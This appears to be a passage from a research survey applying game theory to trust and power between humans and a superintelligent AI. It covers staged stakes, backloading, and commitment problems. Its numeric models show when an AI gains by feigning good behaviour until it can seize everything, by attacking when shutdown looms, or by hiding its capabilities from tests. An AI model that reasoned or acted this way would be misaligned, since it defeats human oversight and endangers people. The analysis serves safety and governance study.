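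Starting small limits what people can lose while they find out whether a partner is honest. It also lets them save the partner's best rewards for later, so the partner has more to lose by cheating. Both effects would be useful in a bargain with a superintelligence, but each requires the stakes to rise at a different speed.

### Finding out whom to trust

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. They set the stakes together, and either can betray the other at any moment. A trustworthy partner will keep cooperating as long as the other does, while an untrustworthy one will betray sooner or later. Two trustworthy partners can build lasting cooperation if they start with small enough stakes, however much they distrust each other at first.

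In a later model, only one side can betray, which is closer to the case of a superintelligence. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a principal who chooses the stakes in each period, from zero to a fixed maximum, and an agent who then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both sides in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the agent's gain and the principal's loss are also proportional to the stakes. The principal doesn't know how much the agent would gain by betraying.

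Suppose the principal is humanity and the agent is an AI with a discount factor of 0.85. If full cooperation brings the AI 1 in each period, its discounted total is about 6.7. The AI would be trustworthy in Watson's sense if it could take 5 by betraying humanity, but not if it could take 10. This depends on whether it gains more from keeping the bargain than from breaking it, not on whether it cares about people.

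If people could choose only between full stakes and no deal, they would need to be fairly confident that the AI was trustworthy. Suppose they gain as much from cooperation as the AI does, discount at the same rate and lose 20 if it betrays them at full stakes. They should then accept only if there is at least a 75% chance that the AI is trustworthy. Hua and Watson prove that, if the stakes can start low, cooperation is possible however small that chance is.

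The stakes cannot rise too quickly. An untrustworthy AI that expects them to be much higher next year will behave well this year and betray next year. People therefore have to raise the stakes slowly enough for such an AI to prefer a small betrayal now, but they may not want to stick to that plan. If every untrustworthy AI betrayed in the first year, people would want to move to full stakes in the second, but an AI that expected this would not betray in the first.

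Watson's two papers on starting small treat this problem differently. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 1999, published in a journal in 2002) studies the best plans available to the partners, in which trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. The renegotiation paper also requires that the partners not want to rewrite the plan along the way. Only one plan meets this requirement, and in it separation takes longer.

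Hua and Watson describe two ways people might depart from a plan for raising the stakes. If all the untrustworthy agents had already left, people would skip ahead. If all of them were waiting until the last increase to betray, people would keep postponing it. In plans that avoid both problems, the stakes rise gradually and the untrustworthy agents betray over time, starting with those who have the most to gain.

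Humans would probably find it hard to stick to a plan that raised the stakes slowly. Once an AI had behaved well for a few years, companies would want to give it more responsibility, and each would fear losing business to competitors that moved faster. An AI that expected this would have a good reason to behave well for those few years.

### Paying the stronger party later

Even if people knew exactly how tempted an AI was, they might still want to start small. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 receives 10 in every period, starting now. The remaining payments are always worth 100, so it keeps the bargain as long as the prize for breaking it is no more than 100. Now suppose people instead pay it nothing for the first five periods and 16.9 in every period after that.

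| Period | Value of remaining payments, if steady | Value of remaining payments, if deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 111 |
| 2 | 100 | 123 |
| 3 | 100 | 137 |
| 4 | 100 | 152 |
| 5 and later | 100 | 169 |

At the start, the AI values both schedules equally. But if people defer the payments, the AI has more to lose in every later period, so people can safely let the prize grow to 169. Until the payments begin, the safe prize grows by about 11% a period, which is the AI's discount rate.

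Economists call this backloading. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, explain that it costs nothing if both sides discount at the same rate and care only about the total value of what they receive. In a 1994 paper, they had applied the idea to a foreign company investing in a country whose government could seize the investment. The company invests little at first, when the government has little to lose by seizing it. As the government's best rewards get closer, it has more to lose, and the company can safely invest more. (How governments actually behaved is a matter for the historical cases discussed later.)

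*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) shows that the pattern is very general. In Ray's model, a principal must honour the current agreement but can refuse to make another, while an agent can break the current one. An agreement is efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Ray proves that every efficient agreement reaches the terms best for the agent within a finite time.

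Suppose the principal still expects to profit from the relationship later. The principal could offer the agent some of that profit if the agent makes a sacrifice now. The agent would then have more to lose by cheating, so the two sides could raise the stakes and both gain. They can repeat this until the principal has no future profit left to offer. This reasoning applies only when the temptation to cheat is limiting the stakes, because a very patient agent can be trusted with full stakes from the start.

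In one of Ray's examples, a lender deals with a borrower who can refuse to repay. At first, the lender takes everything the borrower produces, and the loans get larger over time. Later, the loans stay the same size and the borrower keeps all the profit after covering the lender's costs. The lender's early bargaining power affects only how long the first phase lasts, not the final terms.

These results are uncomfortable if humans are the principal and a superintelligence is the agent. Under the final terms, people would get no more from the bargain than they could get without it. How bad that would be depends on what they could do without the AI. They might live well if they still had their own farms, power stations and skills, but might not if they had come to rely on the AI for food.

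The results also suggest that a falling human share could help keep the peace. If people got most of the gains from trade early and the AI got most of them later, the AI would have a growing reason to be patient. Its prospect of a larger share would protect people, even though they might seem to be slowly losing their place in the economy.

But the AI's share rewards it for keeping the bargain only if it would lose that share by breaking the bargain. Much of the fall in the human share would come from AIs saving more than people do, and they could keep doing that after a seizure. The fall encourages the AI to keep the bargain only to the extent that it comes from something people would stop providing after a breach, such as work on increasingly generous terms.

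People also can't do much by saving up for the AI's later rewards, because the AI could seize the savings. The rewards have to be something that doesn't exist yet, such as future human work, or something the AI can't take. But the value of human work may stop growing.

Backloading also requires larger payments if the AI is less patient than people are. To an AI that discounts at 30% a year, a payment delayed by ten years must be about 14 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same. *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014) cites work by Opp and Zhu on partners who discount at different rates. If the agent can also run off with some of what it receives, there are reasons to pay it early as well as late, and its rewards may repeatedly rise and fall.

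An AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promises. Ray notes that a principal who loses nothing by replacing the agent will do so before the good terms begin, so every efficient agreement in that case has terms that stay the same over time. This is a serious problem for promises to today's AI models, which developers replace often. It is less serious if the principal would lose something by replacing the agent, or if future agents can see how the principal treated earlier ones and refuse to deal with one that broke its promises. A superintelligence that nobody could replace might have less reason to worry about this, but it could still doubt that a later generation would honour the terms.

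### How fast the stakes can rise

Backloading works best if the AI's prospects improve quickly, but a test of its honesty requires the stakes to rise slowly. To see how slowly, suppose an AI gets a benefit of 1 in the current period. If it breaches the bargain, it also gets a prize of k, and the relationship ends. (Earlier, k was the growth rate of the prize, but here it is a multiple of the current benefit.) The benefit and the prize both grow at a rate h each period.

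If the AI never breaches, the bargain is worth 1/(1 − d(1 + h)) to it. A breach now would bring 1 + k. Lasting cooperation therefore pays if

d(1 + h) ≥ k/(1 + k)

An AI that means to betray can do it now or collect this period's benefit and do it in the next one. Waiting brings 1 now and a betrayal worth (1 + h)(1 + k) a period later, so it pays if

1 + d(1 + h)(1 + k) ≥ 1 + k

This rearranges to the same condition. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.85 and a k of 9, the threshold is growth of about 5.9% a period. The AI betrays at once if the stakes grow more slowly than that. With faster growth, it waits until the stakes level off and then seizes the prize, so it would never betray if the growth lasted forever.

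The threshold is higher for AIs with more to gain.

| Prize as a multiple of the current benefit (k) | Growth at which waiting starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 4 | −5.9% |
| 6 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 5.9% |
| 19 | 11.8% |
| 99 | 16.5% |

Only the AI with a k of 4 is trustworthy, because it would cooperate even if the stakes were slowly shrinking. If the stakes grew by 3% a period, the AIs with a k of 9 or more would betray immediately, and people would learn not to trust them. At 17% growth, all five would cooperate, including the untrustworthy ones. Above 17.6%, the discount rate that corresponds to a discount factor of 0.85, an AI does better by waiting than by betraying immediately, however large the prize for betrayal is.

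This is also why backloading makes it harder to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones. In the earlier example, deferring the payments let the prize grow at the AI's discount rate. While the prize grows that fast, an AI that plans to betray people loses nothing by waiting, and it collects any benefits in the meantime. It would therefore act like an honest AI until the prize's growth slowed.

Testing an AI at a safe pace takes a long time. If the stakes grow by 5.9% a period, they take about 81 periods to rise from 1% of their full size to 100%. If a period is a year, an economy growing by 30% a year would expand more than a billionfold in that time.

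Starting small also helps people less than it seems to if every untrustworthy AI betrays in the first period. People lose less to an untrustworthy AI, but they also gain less from a trustworthy one while the stakes slowly rise. In the example where people lose 20 from a betrayal at full stakes, the chance that the AI is trustworthy would still have to be about two thirds for the bargain to be worthwhile, compared with three quarters if they went straight to full stakes.

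Starting small helps much more if the betrayals are spread out. At exactly 5.9% growth, an AI with a k of 9 is indifferent between betraying now and later, so different AIs might betray at different times. People at least break even in any period when the chance of betrayal is at most 1 in 21, because they then have at least 20 chances of gaining 1 for each chance of losing 20. If the chance were 1 in 21 in each of the 81 periods, only about 2% of AIs would get through without betraying, and all of those would be trustworthy. So people could reasonably begin even if they thought an AI had only a 2% chance of being trustworthy, and they could accept even worse odds if the stakes started lower.

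Rapid growth in the wider economy changes the threshold because it affects how much the AI discounts the future. An AI that can earn 30% a year on its investments has a discount factor of about 0.77, so with a k of 9 it waits to betray humans only if the stakes grow by at least 17% a year. If trade with humans grew faster than that during a boom, untrustworthy AIs would stay hidden, whereas slower growth in trade would expose them.

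### What happens in experiments

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma twice. The total stakes were fixed, and a computer divided them at random between the two rounds. *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) compares the results with new sessions in which the players proposed the division themselves. In each round, a player could take some tokens or give the partner three times as many.

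The earlier experiment had 110 players and 1,100 pairings. Pairs earned the most when about 64% of the stakes were in the second round, nearly twice as much as in the first. The best division was almost the same when players chose the division themselves, but many had to learn to put more in the second round. In two sessions with 44 players in total, the share who tended to do so rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In a longer session with 22 players, it rose from 45% to 64%.

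Putting even more into the second round lowered earnings. In Andreoni and colleagues' theory, this happens because even players who plan to cheat will cooperate when little is at stake in the first round, so their partners learn less. Cheating in the second round also becomes more tempting. The same problem limits how fast the stakes can rise with an AI.

Kartal and colleagues studied a longer relationship. In each round, a sender chose no, low, medium or high trust, and the receiver could then return the trust or default. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned it. In the basic version, a receiver got 15 in a round without trust, 22 for returning low trust, 42 for defaulting on low trust and 72 for defaulting on medium trust. The receivers' discount factor was 0.5.

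Suppose a selfish receiver faces low trust and expects the sender to stop trusting after a default. Defaulting now is worth 42 plus 15 for the later rounds, or 57. If the sender will offer medium trust in the next round, returning the trust now and defaulting then is worth 22 + 0.5 × 87, or 65.5, so the receiver waits. If the sender will offer low trust again, waiting a round is worth only 50.5, so the receiver defaults now. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues calculate, a sender whose low trust has been returned once offers low trust again with a probability of about 79%. If the sender raised trust faster, selfish receivers would have a reason to return low trust and default later, when more is at stake.

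The experiment had 684 participants across four pairs of games. In each pair, one group could raise trust gradually and the other could choose only between high trust and none. Senders who could raise trust gradually mostly followed recognizable strategies, most commonly the one the theory predicts. But the gradual option raised the two players' combined earnings in only one of the four pairs. In that pair, three of every eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, and senders gained relatively little when a receiver returned their trust. In the other pairs, most senders were willing to risk high trust anyway, and the gradual option either made no difference to earnings or lowered them.

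This suggests that starting small is worth the delay only when trust is risky. Trusting a superintelligence would be very risky, since people could lose everything they own in a single betrayal, so the case for caution is stronger than in most of these games. But as Kartal and colleagues also note, knowing which round is last undermines gradual trust, just as it undermines other cooperation.

A third experiment concerns people's confidence in one another rather than the temptation to cheat. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which the least cooperative member determines how well the group does. The stakes were high throughout for some groups, jumped from low to high after a few periods for others, and rose gradually for a third set. The third set coordinated best once the stakes were high. People seem to learn from small successes that they can rely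 on one another, and a sudden jump loses some of that benefit. This could matter for humans who must cooperate with each other in dealing with AI, but it is weak evidence about an AI that would gain by cheating.

All of these experiments involved people playing for modest sums, and a schedule that exposed selfish volunteers might not expose a more calculating superintelligence.

### Who would set the pace

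Starting small protects people only if the AI can take no more than they have entrusted to it. In Hua and Watson's model, the principal sets both the benefit and the prize by choosing the stakes. This reasonably describes an AI that runs one factory and could not conquer the rest of the economy. But if a superintelligence could already seize everything, keeping trade small would not make the prize any smaller.

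Starting small could then do harm. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 could either seize a prize of 100 or get 12 in every period from full trade. Full trade is worth 120 today, so the AI would keep the bargain. If trade instead began at a tenth of that level and grew by 5.9% a period until it was complete, it would be worth only about 24, and the AI would seize the prize immediately. With an AI that strong, people would do better to begin with as much trade as they could.

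So the stakes have to start low before the AI is able to take over, and people would have to keep them from rising too fast as the economy grew. For the AI that discounts at 30% and has a k of 9, the stakes would have to grow by less than 17% a year. If the economy grew by 25% a year, people would have to cut the share of it they entrusted to the AI by more than 6% each year, which would halve that share in about ten years. They would be reducing the AI's share while it was becoming more capable and its owners had more to gain by using it.

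People would still have some control, because governments could decide when AIs may run power grids, own land or command weapons, and could tie each step to a record of good behaviour. In the last ten games of Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, pairs who had chosen a fairly even division of the stakes themselves earned about 19% more than pairs who had been given such a division by the computer. Part of the difference may reflect the kind of players who chose these divisions, but players also seemed to treat the choice as a sign of what their partners intended. If growth or competition between companies sets the stakes, an AI's acceptance of a slow schedule can't serve as a sign of what it intends.

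A long period of slow, careful testing would also not be enough if a jump followed it. Suppose the stakes stay constant for twenty periods and then rise suddenly. With a discount factor of 0.85 and a k of 9, an AI that expected them to rise more than about ninefold would gain more by behaving well for all twenty periods and then seizing the larger prize than by betraying at the start. And if a new, more capable model took over after the jump, the old model's good record would be little evidence of whether the new one would keep the bargain.

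## How shifting power changes who is tempted, and when

A superintelligence would gain the strength to take whatever it wanted only over time. Growth would help, since a bigger share of the world's chips, factories and power stations brings military strength as well as wealth. At first, people could switch it off or stop its development. During that time, humans also have to decide whether to keep the peace, and they may be the first to be tempted to break it.

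### A promise the rising side cannot make

Political scientists have studied this problem in relations between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful division of what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they might fight anyway is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to stay generous.

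In Fearon's model, the rising state proposes a division in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war gets everything from then on. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will offer just enough to prevent a war, whatever it promised earlier. The declining state can foresee this, and if even getting everything in dispute today would not make up for the terms it will have to accept later, it attacks while its chances of winning are still good.

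In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept as its rival grows stronger. It need not expect an attack, and neither side has misjudged the other. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, even if it never invaded anyone. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. This worry made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

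Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and works out the most that a rising side can credibly offer. The rising side can give up everything there is to divide today, but it can credibly promise only the share of future benefits that it couldn't win by fighting at that point.

To put this in a formula, count everything the two sides will ever divide as 1, in today's value. Let q be the effective discount factor, d(1 + g), so that 1 − q is the part that arrives before power shifts and q is the part that arrives afterwards. The declining side could secure a share p by fighting today, at a cost of c, and will be able to hold a share p′ tomorrow. Fighting pays if

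p − c > (1 − q) + q × p′

Suppose p is 0.6, c is 0.1 and p′ is 0.3. Fighting is then worth 0.5. If q is 0.7, the best peaceful offer is worth 0.3 + 0.21, or 0.51, and peace just holds. If q is 0.9, the best offer is worth 0.1 + 0.27, or 0.37, and peace fails, even though the balance of power and the cost of fighting haven't changed.

### Why growth makes early conflict more tempting

Growth raises q. In the table, power shifts ten years from now, the declining side discounts at 5% a year, and fighting is again worth 0.5.

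| Yearly growth of what is in dispute | Part of the value that comes after the shift (q) | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.57 | peace |
| 1% | 68% | 0.53 | peace |
| 2% | 75% | 0.48 | fighting |
| 3% | 83% | 0.42 | fighting |
| 4% | 91% | 0.36 | fighting |

At 4% growth, the ten years before the shift contain only 9% of the total value, so a rising side would be offering very little even if it gave up everything for that decade.

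In the keep condition, growth discouraged a breach through a high q. When power is shifting, a high q has the opposite effect because it makes the future worth fighting over.

The table holds the discount rate at 5%. If that rate rose along with growth, as the Ramsey rule implies, q might not rise at all. But faster growth would probably also make power shift sooner. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 1%, q is 0.68 if power shifts in ten years and 0.96 if it shifts in one.

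The speed of the shift also matters because, under Powell's general condition, peace breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose both sides are very patient and a war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute. They will then fight if the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points at once. A sudden fall of 30 points would therefore cause a war, but a fall of 6 points in each of five periods need not. If a war would destroy half of what is in dispute, no shift would be large enough to cause one.

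Assadi also thinks speed matters, and expects AIs to be more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful AI society appears suddenly than if AIs join human organizations gradually. However, Assadi doubts that the balance of power decides whether property is safe. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet the seller's property is safe. But Amazon and the seller are both subject to a government stronger than either of them, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

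### Stopping the AI while people still can

Humans can fight without going to war. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) gives them the option of halting the move to more capable AI and keeping their current terms. They halt if they expect worse terms later, even when some later division would leave both sides better off than a halt. If the AI could commit to such a division in advance, humans would have no reason to halt.

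Mohseni therefore recommends building ways for AI to commit itself while people can still stop it, because any terms agreed later will reflect its greater strength. This is difficult because the commitment has to bind an AI that may one day be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

Fearon describes another remedy, in which the rising side limits its own strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI might similarly accept a cap on its computing power, or leave chip factories under human control. Either step would be more convincing than a promise of good behaviour, provided the AI could not quickly undo it.

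Human strength can also shrink without anyone acting aggressively. Mohseni measures the damage people could do as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If they could destroy a fifth of its yearly output today, and that amount stayed the same while output grew by 30% a year, the fraction would fall to about 1.5% in ten years. Mohseni defines people's leverage as the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them plus the fraction they could destroy. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need.

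The analysis so far treats humanity as one careful planner. In practice, a company or country that halted alone would mostly lose ground to its competitors, and politicians often care little about what happens in twenty years. Short-sighted people would be less likely to start an early conflict, but more likely to let their bargaining power decline.

### Why an AI might wait

The side getting stronger has the opposite incentive. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.9 and gains 5 a year from trade, so permanent peace is worth 50. A successful takeover would be worth 100 and a failed one would be worth nothing. The AI's chance of success is 30% now and rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 100%.

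| Years until takeover | Chance of success | Value today of trading until then and taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 70% | 63 |
| 6 | 90% | 71 |
| 7 | 100% | 74 |
| 8 | 100% | 72 |

At first the AI easily meets the keep condition, because an immediate takeover is worth 30 and peace is worth 50. From the third year on, a takeover would be worth more than permanent peace, but the AI keeps trading until the seventh, when it is certain to win. Humans could learn almost nothing about its plans from its good behaviour until then. Betrayers who wait for larger stakes behave the same way, but this AI would wait even if the prize never grew.

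An AI whose circumstances never changed would have no such reason to wait. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a steady reward and faces a fixed chance of being shut down in each period. It can remove that risk through a takeover that always succeeds but carries a one-time loss. The AI therefore takes over immediately or never.

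In Saklakov's model, a more far-sighted AI is more dangerous. If the chance of shutdown is 1% a period, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up nearly 49 periods' reward to take over. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 wouldn't take over even if it had to give up only the current period's reward, because it cares too little about the later risk of shutdown.

In the example with rising strength, adding a risk of shutdown makes the AI attack earlier. If people have a 20% chance of shutting it down in each year that it waits, it attacks after two years, when it has only a 50% chance of winning. Replacing models frequently could have the same effect, unless a model expected its successors to share its goals. An early attack is better for people than a later one because they might still be able to defeat it.

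But the threat of shutdown can also make an otherwise peaceful AI attack. If the AI's chance of a successful attack stayed at 45%, attacking would be worth 45 to it and peace 50, so it would keep the peace when nobody threatened it. A 20% yearly risk of shutdown would reduce the value of peace to about 18, and the AI would attack at once.

Fearon compares two sides that would each gain by striking first to a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. The advantage of striking first leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, but Fearon thinks it seldom rules out peace altogether. He notes that Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

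Mohseni shows why people could fail if they rely on capability tests to stop an AI in time. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its abilities, whether or not it shares human goals. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and the tests catch 30% of the AIs that hide. It will then hide if it loses less than 70 by doing so. The result applies only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since people would otherwise halt AIs that looked weak as well. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

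### How strong is too strong?

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power AI. A moderate-power AI is roughly as capable as humans and might escape their control, but fighting them would be a real risk. A high-power AI could reliably defeat humanity. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights can make a difference mainly at the middle level, which they expect to cover a wide range of systems.

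Some argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost its reasons to cooperate. It would have to be able either to defeat humans while losing little, before they could destroy the resources it wanted, or to meet its needs so fully that it gained nothing by leaving some work to people. An AI could be superhuman in most ways and still meet neither condition.

Their example of the cost of war shows a weakness in the argument. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. Now suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%. It can expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%, so both sides prefer peace only if humans get between 8% and 28%.

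War is just as wasteful as before, and both sides can still gain by avoiding it. But if humans had kept half of all resources at the beginning, they could no longer keep that share. Salib and Goldstein give good reasons to think that some peaceful bargain will last a long time, but those reasons don't show that the AI will keep the one it made when it was weaker. Humans who saw the change coming could also be tempted to fight first. Even if they expected to keep the full 28%, fighting immediately for 40% would be better for them once q was above about 0.83.

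Goldstein (2025) uses the same theory of bargaining to analyze a possible war between humanity and AI with broadly human abilities, and treats commitment problems as one of the main causes of such a war.

Salib and Goldstein concede that giving AIs rights could make matters worse in one case. A moderate-power AI with rights keeps the peace at first because it benefits from trade, but it uses its earnings to become a high-power AI, no longer has any reason to cooperate, and attacks. Humans would have had some chance against the original AI and might have learned not to build another, but they have no chance against the stronger one.

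They reply that moderate-power AIs without rights would attack almost immediately, so at worst rights delay a war that was coming anyway. They add in a footnote that delay helps an attacker that can use the time to plan, as long as it keeps the advantage of striking first. That seems to weaken the reply considerably. Suppose humans would have an even chance of surviving a war today and no chance later. Rights then improve humanity's odds of survival only if they are more than 50% likely to prevent the war for good, though the years of peace would also be worth something.

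Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights to stop it from reaching high power. The AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It would have to tell regulators how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped it towards high power, because early violations might do no visible harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, since many cooperating copies could upset the balance of power.

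These rules work by threatening an AI with the loss of what it gains from trade, so they are most effective while it is still weak. As the AI comes to need humans less, the penalty weakens just as breaking the rules brings more power. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people increase their own strength, for example with an off switch that works only some of the time, since even a chance of being shut down could deter the AI. To keep the balance, though, human defences would have to improve as quickly as the AI did.

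### When today's gains become tomorrow's power

So far, power has shifted regardless of who gets what, but it can also depend on who gets what. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) find that two rivals can waste more on conflict when they care more about the future. They also waste more when their resources could grow faster, when they start out richer and when conflict is more effective.

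Suppose humans and an AI both want a data centre that is worth 10 to its owner. The owner will also be stronger in later disputes, and so get an extra 5% of everything the two sides divide from then on. If everything they will divide is worth 100 today, the data centre is worth 15 in total. If faster growth or greater patience raises that 100 to 1,000, the data centre is worth 60, and each side can justify spending four times as much to win it.

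Tingley reaches a similar conclusion about a side that expects to lose bargaining strength. Such a side has more reason to fight now if it values the future more, or if the relationship is more likely to last until its position has weakened. Tingley notes that most research, including most experiments, has instead linked a longer future to more cooperation.

Some concessions are therefore much riskier than others. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but Fearon writes that the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Giving an AI a chip factory or control of a power grid could raise the same fear, while paying it in goods that didn't make it stronger would not.

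Fearon finds that this kind of dispute leads to war only if the smallest possible concession would greatly change a side's chance of winning. People could hand over computing power in small amounts, but control over chip factories may be harder to divide.

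## Does the temptation peak early or fade as humans become cheap?

Growth makes an AI more likely to win a fight with humans. But it can also make everything humans own trivial compared with what the AI already has, and it gives the AI more to lose if other AIs stop trusting it. A small model illustrates how these effects might combine, though its numbers are not estimates.

### How the gain rises and falls

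Suppose an AI has wealth Y, and humans own things that would be worth 100 to it. Humans also have a fighting strength of 20, so an attack succeeds with probability Y/(Y + 20). If the attack fails, the AI loses all of Y. If it succeeds, the AI gains 100 but loses 1% of its own wealth, because other AIs fear being next and trust it less. The expected gain from attacking is

Y(100 − 0.01Y)/(Y + 20) − 20Y/(Y + 20) = Y(80 − 0.01Y)/(Y + 20)

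In the table, the AI starts with 10, and its wealth grows continuously at 50% a year.

| Year | AI wealth | Chance of winning | Expected gain | Gain relative to AI wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33% | 27 | 266% |
| 2 | 27 | 58% | 46 | 169% |
| 4 | 74 | 79% | 62 | 84% |
| 7.3 | 380 | 95% | 72 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,484 | 99% | 64 | 4% |
| 12 | 4,034 | 99.5% | 39 | 1% |
| 13.4 | 8,000 | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
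| 14 | 10,966 | 99.8% | −30 | −0.3% |

The gain rises for about seven years as the AI becomes more likely to win. It then falls, because 1% of the AI's wealth keeps growing while human holdings stay at 100. After about 13 years the AI has no reason to attack, although it would almost certainly win.

The model leaves out trade. If continued trade with humans were worth more than 72 to the AI, it would keep the peace throughout.

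The AI wouldn't necessarily attack when the gain was largest. If it didn't discount the future at all, it would wait for the peak. If it discounted at 10% a year, it would attack after about four years. And if it could invest what it seized at 50% a year, it would attack immediately, with only one chance in three of winning. To that AI, a gain of 72 in year seven is worth about 1.9 today, compared with 27 for attacking now. (All of this assumes that the AI values every unit of wealth equally. With an η of 1, it would never accept any risk of losing everything.)

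Human strength does little to reduce the danger of an attack as the AI grows richer. A richer AI is less likely to be defeated but has more to lose, and these effects nearly cancel. The expected loss from defeat is 20Y/(Y + 20), which is never more than 20. The AI therefore gains from attacking whenever human holdings are worth more than 20 plus 1% of its wealth.

### What makes it fade

With no trust to lose, the AI's expected gain from attacking is 80Y/(Y + 20), which rises towards 80 as Y grows. The gain also keeps rising if an attack loses the AI a fixed amount of trust. If that loss were always 50, the gain would rise towards 30, and if it were more than 80, the AI would never attack. So a fixed penalty deters the AI from the start or not at all, whereas even a tiny penalty eventually deters it if the penalty grows with the AI's wealth.

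| Share of its wealth the AI loses by attacking | Wealth at which attacking stops paying | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 9 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 18 |
| One millionth | 80 million | 32 |
| Nothing | never | never |

The temptation also may not fade if human holdings grow. If humans always owned ten times as much as the AI, as they do at the start of the example, the gain from attacking would rise without limit. With a 1% penalty, the temptation can fade only if human holdings fall to about 1% of the AI's wealth.

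Human holdings might instead grow continuously at 25% a year while the AI's wealth grows at 50%. An attack would then be profitable for nearly 28 years instead of 13. The gain would peak at about 25,000 in year 25, hundreds of times the earlier peak, though by then it would equal only 1% of the AI's wealth. People who invest well therefore remain tempting targets for longer, even as their share of the economy shrinks.

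### The prize as time saved

An AI that will soon be enormously rich anyway may care less about how much it could seize than about how much sooner it would reach a given level of wealth. If humans own a share s of all wealth and the AI owns the rest, seizing the human share multiplies the AI's wealth by 1/(1 − s). In an economy that doubles every year, ordinary growth would multiply it by the same factor in log₂(1/(1 − s)) years.

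| Human share of all wealth | Time saved if the economy doubles every year | Time saved at 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 23 years |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 5 days | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 13 hours | 12 days |
| One millionth | 46 seconds | 18 minutes |

Fast growth reduces the time an AI would save by seizing human property, even if the human share stays the same, because the AI could soon build as much itself. If humans owned 1% of everything and the AI could build that much in under a week, it would lose more time than it saved by fighting a war that delayed its economy by a week.

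How much a few days matter depends on why the AI is in a hurry. Over the very long run, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. A signal sent from Earth today could only ever reach a region with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year a year, so the region's volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. If an AI wanted only to end up with as much matter as possible, a five-day delay would reduce its total by about one part in 350 billion.

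For an AI competing with an equal rival in an economy that doubles every year, the same five days would leave it 1% smaller than the rival. That could matter a great deal if the two were about to fight.

### Does a small cost need a reason?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that a superintelligence would have to give up something to spare Earth, even if only a little. He is replying to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap for light to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output.

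Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it but would need a reason to pay. If the superintelligence's economy doubled every year, leaving a gap in its solar collectors for that sunlight would delay its growth by about a fiftieth of a second.

Humans may be unable to buy the sunlight from a superintelligence, because it could probably use that sunlight to make whatever they offered in exchange. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 if he can get a cheaper one elsewhere, however much he would enjoy it.

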